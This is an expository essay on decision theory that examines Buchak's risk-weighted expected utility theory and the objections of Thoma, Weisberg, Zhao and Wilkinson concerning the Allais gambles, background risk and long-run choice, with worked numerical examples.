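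Briggs's example is whether to buy a frozen yogurt, or "frogurt", that may be cursed. It may also come with a free topping, which may contain the additive E212. Not buying it has utility 0. If the six possibilities are equally likely, Rhoda weights them like this:

| Frogurt | Utility | Rhoda's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cursed, topping with E212 | −50 | 11/36 |
| Cursed, no topping | −45 | 9/36 |
| Cursed, topping without E212 | −30 | 7/36 |
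| Not cursed, topping with E212 | 10 | 5/36 |
| Not cursed, no topping | 15 | 3/36 |
| Not cursed, topping without E212 | 30 | 1/36 |

Buchak replies that Rhoda can still group states that are adjacent in her ranking. The three cursed states are the three worst, so together they contribute −32.4 to the value of buying, whatever the other states are worth. If she learned that an uncursed frogurt with no topping was worth 25 instead of 15, she would have to recalculate only the contribution of the uncursed states. This holds as long as every cursed state stays below every uncursed one and the probability of a curse does not change.

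Grouping by topping does not work. The two states without a topping contribute −10. If the cursed frogurt with E212 improves from −50 to −40, the cursed frogurt with no topping becomes the worst outcome and gets the largest weight. The states without a topping then contribute −12.5, although nothing about them has changed. The part of L2+ on tickets 1 to 11 is unstable for the same reason, since it pays 1 or 2001 and the other tickets pay amounts in between.

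Buchak concedes two points to Briggs. Unlike in Eulalie's case, a group's contribution does not divide naturally into a probability and a utility. And with three or more groups, it can depend on how likely the other groups are. But she thinks the restriction matches good sense, since a person deciding whether to buy the frogurt should think about the curse before the topping.

That answer is fair for the frogurt, where one question matters far more than the others. It helps less when Rhoda compares several risky options, because states that are adjacent in her ranking for one option may be far apart in her ranking for another. No single grouping of states then simplifies the whole decision.

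### The Allais gambles in the grand world

In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) use the difficulty of simplifying to object to Buchak's treatment of the Allais gambles. They begin with a gamble that has equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 utils. With r(p) = p², its REU is 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. An even chance of 0 or 1 is worth 1/4 on its own, so if we lump the two worse outcomes together, the gamble becomes a two-thirds chance of 1/4 and a one-third chance of 2, with an REU of 4/9. The REU changes because it depends on the worst outcome and its probability, and lumping changes both.

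Buchak therefore holds that people should apply her formula only to final outcomes, whose value does not depend on anything else about the world. A million dollars is not a final outcome, because its value depends on whether the winner falls ill, loses the money in a lawsuit, or has a better life than anyone expected. Yet Buchak introduced her theory with Allais gambles whose outcomes were sums of money.

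Thoma and Weisberg replace each sum of money with a spread of possible lives. The original prizes were nothing, $1 million and $5 million. In her book, Buchak gave them utilities of 0, 1 and 2, which are the 0, 1000 and 2000 of L1 to L4 divided by 1000. Each prize becomes a normal distribution, or bell curve, centered on its old utility, with a standard deviation (a measure of its spread) of 0.2. L1 becomes a single bell curve around 1. L2 combines three bell curves, with 1% of the probability in the one around 0, 89% in the one around 1 and 10% in the one around 2.

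| Gamble | REU with fixed prizes | REU with spread-out prizes |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 0.887 |
| L2 | 0.9901 | 0.900 |
| L3 | 0.0121 | −0.079 |
| L4 | 0.02 | −0.073 |

Rhoda now prefers L2 to L1 and L4 to L3, just as Eulalie does. Another way of calculating her values makes the reason easier to see. With r(p) = p², the REU of a gamble equals the average result of playing it twice, independently, and keeping the worse result. Two plays of L1 always give the same prize, so the worse result always reflects the spread around that prize, which lowers the value of L1 by about 0.113. Two plays of L2 give the same prize only about 80% of the time. When the prizes differ, they are so far apart that the spread hardly matters. The spread therefore lowers the value of L2 by only about 0.090, and the difference is enough to overturn L1's lead of 0.0099.

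A standard deviation of 0.2 is already small, since it implies near certainty that life without the million will be worse than the life one would normally expect with it. Larger standard deviations only increase Rhoda's preference for L2. Thoma and Weisberg also tried making her more cautious, using risk functions of the form r(p) = pˣ with values of x up to 10. None produced the Allais preferences, because as x rises she starts to prefer L3 to L4 before she starts to prefer L1 to L2.

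A standard deviation of 0.1 allows the Allais preferences for x between 2.05 and about 2.9. But it also implies a less than 1 in 10²³ chance that a millionaire's life will be no better than the one she expected without the money. At a standard deviation of 0.19, x must lie between 2.5 and 2.6. Thoma and Weisberg think even x = 2 is extreme, since such a person would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299. The Allais preferences are common, so they should not depend on an unusual and finely tuned attitude to risk.

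One could let people decide how much detail to include. The philosopher Edward McClennen held that wherever a person stops, the details she leaves out are irrelevant to her evaluation. Thoma and Weisberg answer that the same person will care about those details in other decisions, such as how to invest the million. Her values would then have to change with the way she framed each choice.

### Buchak's replies

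In 2017 Buchak offered two replies, one of which is to build a more realistic model. She thinks $5 million is worth less than twice as much as $1 million to most people, and uses a ratio of 1.3 to 1. With this ratio, the model allows the Allais preferences when r(p) = p² and the standard deviation is 0.1. But the ratio is rather low. On the logarithmic utility function Buchak offers for comparison, it fits someone who starts with only about $5,000.

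Buchak agrees that 0.1 is too small a spread, so she also makes the distributions lopsided. A million dollars protects people from the worst possibilities, so she gives it a high peak with a long tail toward worse lives. She gives winning nothing a low peak with a long tail toward better ones. The Allais preferences then still hold with a spread she gives as 0.17, and the million has a 0.003 probability of yielding less than 0.5 utils.

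Thoma and Weisberg answered in 2019 that Buchak had not justified the lopsided shape, because a million dollars makes the best possibilities more likely as well as making the worst ones less likely. They also found that she had mistaken a scale parameter, 0.17, for the standard deviation. The two are equal only for a symmetrical bell curve. The standard deviation is 0.106, hardly more than the value she had rejected.

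The resulting probabilities are still hard to believe. The chance that life with the million will be no better than the life one expected without it is about 3 in 10 million, but Weisberg's own chance of dying prematurely within a year was about 4,000 times that. The chance that life with the million will be at least as good as the life one would expect with $5 million is about 5 in a billion. Without the lopsidedness, this last chance would have been a more reasonable 0.0013.

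Buchak also replies that the Allais gambles are a thought experiment. Someone who answers the trolley problem by offering to jump onto the tracks has not accepted its terms. Similarly, people considering L1 should treat the million as a stand-in for something valuable in itself and ignore the chance that it will make them miserable. The simple version is then the grand-world problem, and REU theory fits the usual answers to it. If people ought to consider the complex version instead, the reasoning behind their usual answers does not apply, and REU theory rightly does not endorse their preferences.

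Buchak supports this with studies in which people showed the same pattern when the outcomes were grades or health. In Oliver's 2003 study of health outcomes, 14 of 38 people had preferences like Allais's. Of the seven of these who explained both choices, two gave reasons that suggested extra weight on bad outcomes, two gave reasons that suggested their view of the outcomes had shifted between the choices, and three mixed the two. So some people seem to reason as Buchak describes, but the sample is very small.

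Thoma and Weisberg reply that almost no real choice is simple in the required sense. Health and holidays are valuable in themselves, but whoever receives them is still uncertain about everything else she cares about. A simple Allais problem would have to ask people to imagine having no such uncertainty. Thoma and Weisberg grant that REU theory may fit intuitions about that case. But people seem to have the same intuitions about the complex case, where Buchak agrees that the reasoning does not apply. She has not explained why we should trust these intuitions in the simple case but not in the complex one.

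This reply doesn't refute Buchak's argument from the Allais gambles as an argument about an ideal case, but it is a stronger objection to her aim of allowing for ordinary caution. Thoma and Weisberg challenge REU theorists to find common decisions in which REU's recommendations differ noticeably from those of expected utility theory, which is easier to apply.

Small bets are unlikely to provide them. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) considers an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, the kind of bet Rabin used against expected utility theory. Suppose a person's wealth is already uncertain for unrelated reasons. For any target level of wealth, winning helps if she would otherwise fall short by up to $110, and losing hurts if she would otherwise reach the target with less than $100 to spare. If her possible levels of wealth are spread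 widely enough, the first case is at least as likely as the second for every target. Taking the bet then never lowers her chance of reaching any target, and raises it for some.

Rank-dependent theories, including Buchak's, must recommend a bet of this kind. For one common bell-shaped distribution with fairly thick tails, a standard deviation of about $2,000 is enough. Mu and colleagues estimate a yearly standard deviation of $15,000 for someone with $100,000 in a stock index fund. People who refuse such bets are probably considering them in isolation, which Buchak's theory does not allow.

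The result depends on how large the bet is relative to the other risks a person faces, so Rhoda may still be cautious about a very large gamble, such as putting all her savings into a business. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that the grand-world description must also include Rhoda's future choices, which would further limit how cautious she can be.

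## Whether risk aversion disappears over a lifetime of choices

### Samuelson's colleague

Thoma starts from a bet that the economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague and described in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). The bet gave an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused it but said he would take a hundred such bets. A hundred independent bets win $5,000 on average, with only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall.

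Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximizer cannot prefer to refuse a single bet but accept a hundred of them if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way. Such a person would refuse the hundredth bet whatever had happened in the first ninety-nine, so he would rather have ninety-nine bets than a hundred. By the same reasoning he would rather have ninety-eight than ninety-nine, and so on down to none. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, showed that the two preferences can be consistent without this assumption about wealth. Samuelson also counted only wealth as an outcome. Stefánsson (2018), in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, points out that refusing one bet seems rational if, for instance, losing $100 hurts more than winning $200 pleases.

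REU theory allows both preferences even for someone who cares only about money and values each dollar equally. If the colleague has r(p) = p², one bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25 dollars to him. Two bets together have a 1/4 chance of losing $200, a 1/2 chance of winning $100 and a 1/4 chance of winning $400, so the pair is worth −200 + 0.5625 × 300 + 0.0625 × 300 = −12.50 dollars. Three bets are worth about $9.38, so he declines one or two bets but accepts any series of three or more.

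| Number of bets | REU | REU per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$25 | −$25 |
| 2 | −$12.50 | −$6.25 |
| 3 | $9.38 | $3.13 |
| 100 | about $4,155 | $41.55 |
| 10,000 | about $491,500 | $49.15 |

(The archived draft of Thoma's article gives $4,004.56 for a hundred bets, a slip that does not affect her argument.)

The last column approaches $50, the average winnings from one bet. The total from a long series of bets follows a bell curve. With r(p) = p², the REU of that total is again the average of the worse of two draws, which lies 0.56 standard deviations below the mean. The mean grows in proportion to the number of bets, n, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n. The REU per bet is therefore roughly the mean of one bet minus 0.56 times its standard deviation divided by √n, or 50 − 84.6/√n here. Buchak proved in her book that REU per repetition approaches expected utility in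 this way.

### Thoma's argument

Nobody is likely to offer the colleague a hundred bets at once. But people face many risks of about this size over their lives, and Thoma argues that this undermines REU theory's account of his caution. Her argument has three premises:

1. REU maximizers should choose resolutely.
2. They should choose as they would if they had all their future choices in view.
3. Over many small gambles, the REU per gamble approaches expected utility.

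It follows that REU maximizers should treat small gambles almost exactly as expected utility maximizers do.

Many critics of expected utility theory already accept the first premise, because sophisticated choosers pay for things they could have for free. For example, if the colleague expected to refuse every bet, he would pay up to about $4,155 to bind himself to take all hundred bets. Thoma adds that people often do stick to long-term preferences, as when they hold an investment they could sell at any time. She thinks that if her argument works only against resolute choosers, it gives everyone else another reason to reject resolute choice.

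The second premise extends the idea of a grand-world problem from outcomes to choices. Thoma follows Joyce's standard, on which a decision based on a simplified description is rational only to the extent that the person is justified in believing she would decide the same way with everything in view. REU maximizers often cannot justifiably believe this. Suppose Rhoda can cycle to work, which always takes the same time, or take a train, which may make her late or leave her time for a coffee. If the utilities match those of Samuelson's bet, she will cycle when she plans two days at a time and take the train when she plans three. She will also take the train if she plans two days together with a similar choice about lunch, although lunch has no effect on her journey. Eulalie can consider such independent choices one by one, because the expected utility of the series is the sum of their separate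 expected utilities.

Buchak's proof supports the third premise only for repetitions of the same gamble. Thoma conjectures that the result extends to a lifetime of different gambles. In support, she points out that all of a person's choices in a typical month make up one compound gamble, which the person faces again the next month.

If the premises are true, the colleague's refusal is a mistake by REU theory's own standards. Thoma remarks that the colleague was probably already accepting worse bets every day by keeping retirement savings in stocks. REU theory would then fail to justify the everyday cautious choices it was meant to justify, and the simpler expected utility theory would yield nearly the same recommendations. The risk function would make a noticeable difference only in hypothetical choices that a person faced once and in isolation.

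### Giving up a premise

An REU theorist can avoid this conclusion by rejecting either of the first two premises. If people may plan over any period they like, the colleague may accept all the bets, refuse them all, or group the days so that he accepts some and refuses others. A very cautious person who looks far ahead may then accept a bet that is refused by a bolder person who considers each day separately.

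Dropping the requirement to be resolute has a similar effect, even for someone who considers her whole life. The colleague avoids a sure loss whether he takes every bet or refuses every bet, as long as he does not pay to bind himself. Thoma objects that in both cases the risk function gives a person little guidance. It also does not describe a steady trait of prudence or boldness, as Buchak intended. Thoma's 2018 defense of Rhoda relied on this same freedom, so under that defense the REU formula does little to determine what a person should choose.

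For bets as small as Samuelson's, an REU theorist gains little by rejecting resolute choice, because the background-risk theorem of Mu et al. doesn't depend on later choices. For the same thick-tailed distribution as before, the theorem implies that Samuelson's colleague must accept even a single bet once his wealth has a standard deviation of about $377.

In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* (2021), the philosopher Michael Zhao applies long-run reasoning to morality. In his main example, 1,000 people have a deadly disease. One response has an even chance of saving all of them or none, and the other is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the certain response. But over a hundred independent outbreaks, the risky response has only a 2.8% chance of saving no more lives in total than the certain one. If Rhoda values each life equally, she prefers the certain response for up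 to seven outbreaks and the risky one for eight or more.

Few officials will face eight such outbreaks, so Zhao also considers everyone's decisions together. He argues that each person should follow the rule that would give the best prospects if everyone followed it, and that this rule is to maximize expected moral value. This argument doesn't require any one person to face a long series of decisions, but it does require people to accept rule consequentialism, the view that right acts are those prescribed by the best rules. Zhao concedes that the argument from a single life fails for people with few decisions left, and for any decision whose stakes far outweigh those of all the others.

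### Wilkinson's exceptions

Buchak's survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Thoma's article among worries about inconsistency over time, but does not answer it. Hayden Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* (2022) replies to both Thoma and Zhao. Wilkinson first strengthens their argument. He proves that, for any two gambles with different expected values and any risk function without jumps, REU favors the gamble with the higher expected value after enough repetitions. He also proves that REU favors the higher expected value in a choice made only once, if enough other risky gambles follow. His draft requires only that each later gamble carry some risk, but the combined spread must also keep growing. Similar results hold in expected utility theory for some curved utility functions, so the long-run argument also threatens more orthodox accounts of risk aversion.

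These theorems do not establish how many gambles are enough, and Wilkinson argues that a human life often contains too few. His example is a choice between two charities. A $50 donation to the first is certain to cure one person of blindness. The same donation to the second has a 1 in 100 chance of curing 101 people, so its expected value is slightly higher, at 1.01 cures. Wilkinson states in the draft that someone with r(p) = p² will prefer the risky charity if she faces the choice at least 11 times.

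That figure is much too low. Eleven risky donations have an REU of about 1.11, which is more than one certain cure but far less than eleven. The draft also values 10,000 risky donations at their expected value, about 10,100, but their REU is about 9,533, so 10,000 certain cures are still better. The standard deviation of one risky donation is about 10.05 cures, so the REU of n donations is roughly 1.01n − 0.56 × 10.05 × √n. This exceeds n only when n is greater than about 321,000, which would take 88 years at ten donations a day.

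The same calculation works for other choices. With r(p) = p², the turning point comes after roughly (0.56σ/μ)² repetitions, where σ is the standard deviation and μ is the average advantage of the risky option.

| Risky option and safe alternative | Average advantage | Standard deviation | Repetitions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuelson's bet, or nothing | $50 | $150 | 3 |
| Zhao's risky response, or 400 lives for certain | 100 lives | 500 lives | 8 |
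| Even chance of 2.02 or 0, or 1 for certain | 0.01 | 1.01 | about 3,250 |
| Wilkinson's risky charity, or one certain cure | 0.01 cures | 10.05 cures | about 321,000 |

Preferences change so quickly in Thoma's and Zhao's examples because the risky options are much better on average. When the advantage is small compared with the spread of outcomes, caution can last a lifetime. The correction therefore strengthens Wilkinson's conclusion. Rhoda's attitude, r(p) = p², is enough to keep people preferring the certain cure through many donations, whereas Wilkinson thought this would take a more extreme attitude.

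His example assumes that nothing else of value is at stake. If Rhoda is also uncertain how many people will regain their sight through other causes, that uncertainty affects her evaluation too. If that number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation above about 2,850 people, she should choose the risky charity even if she makes the choice only once. Anyone who judges donations by the total good in the world will have far more uncertainty than that. The problem is less serious for someone who counts only the good she does herself.

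Wilkinson lists other exceptions. If two options have equal expected value, such as 1 for certain and an even chance of 2 or 0, a risk-avoidant person prefers the certain option however often she repeats the choice. But raising the prize from 2 to 2.02 is enough to reverse her preference after about 3,250 repetitions. Stronger risk aversion is a more serious exception, because for any fixed number of repetitions, some risk functions are risk-averse enough that REU and expected value still rank the options differently.

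Later choices do the least to reduce risk aversion when the current stakes are high. Suppose Rhoda will later face 10,000 coin flips that each give her 2 utils or nothing, and must now choose between 1,000 utils for certain and an even chance of 2,200 or nothing. Considered alone, the risky option is worth 550 utils to her. The later flips raise this only to about 578, so she still takes the 1,000, even though the risky option averages 1,100. Wilkinson's real examples of high-stakes choices include choosing a career and Harry Truman's decision to use atomic bombs.

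Thoma limited her conclusion to small stakes, so these cases do not contradict it. Wilkinson denies that agreement about small stakes would make REU theory redundant. He observes that two moral theories may agree about nearly everything people do from day to day, and that we would not reject one of them for that reason. This is a good answer to the charge that REU theory offers no real alternative. But Buchak also wanted to justify ordinary caution about modest risks, and the Truman case does not help her justify the colleague's refusal.

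### Sophisticated choice over the long run

Someone might reject resolute choice to escape the long-run argument, but doing so can mean giving up an almost certain gain. Suppose the colleague is sophisticated, faces one bet a day for a hundred days, and learns each result before the next offer. On the last day he faces a single bet, worth −25, so he refuses. The day before, he foresees this refusal, so he again treats the bet as a single one and refuses. The same reasoning applies back to the first day, so he refuses all hundred bets and gives up the gain.

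This happens because refusing carries no risk, so his later refusals leave no uncertainty to combine with today's bet. Suppose instead that each day he refuses, he must win or lose $10 on a coin flip. He will still refuse Samuelson's bet on the last day. But with about 80 days to go, the small flips he expects have enough combined spread to make that day's bet worth taking, so he will accept on roughly the first twenty days.

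Wilkinson uses his theorem about later gambles to extend this point to cases where even the safe options in later choices are risky. A sophisticated chooser with enough such choices ahead will choose the option with the higher expected value now. In his example, the safe option has a 90% chance of one cure and the risky option again has a 1 in 100 chance of 101 cures. Rhoda would take the risky option only if she had more than 700,000 later choices ahead of her.

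When the colleague learns his results also matters. Thoma holds that a sophisticated colleague refuses every bet even if he learns the results only at the end. That is true only if he ignores accepted bets that are still undecided. If he counts them, he will want a second bet once he has accepted one, because two together are worth −12.50 and one alone is worth −25. Each further bet adds still more. With three days left, he would therefore accept the first bet, foreseeing that he would end up with three, worth 9.38. With a hundred days left, he would accept all hundred bets.

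Thoma also argues that if no bet is known to be the last, backward reasoning has no starting point, and a sophisticated colleague will accept as long as he is likely to face several more. But sophisticated choice is consistent with either accepting the bets or refusing them. He should accept today's bet if he expects to accept the later ones, but if he expects to refuse them, he should evaluate today's bet on its own and refuse it, however many are coming.

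When the series has a known end, a sophisticated chooser becomes more cautious as it approaches, because fewer risks remain to combine with the current one. Wilkinson compares this to the usual advice to move savings into safer investments before retirement. The chooser's decisions vary over her life even though her risk function stays the same. Unlike the variation that Thoma criticized, this does not depend on how she frames her decisions. Someone who knew her risk function and the risks still ahead of her could predict it.
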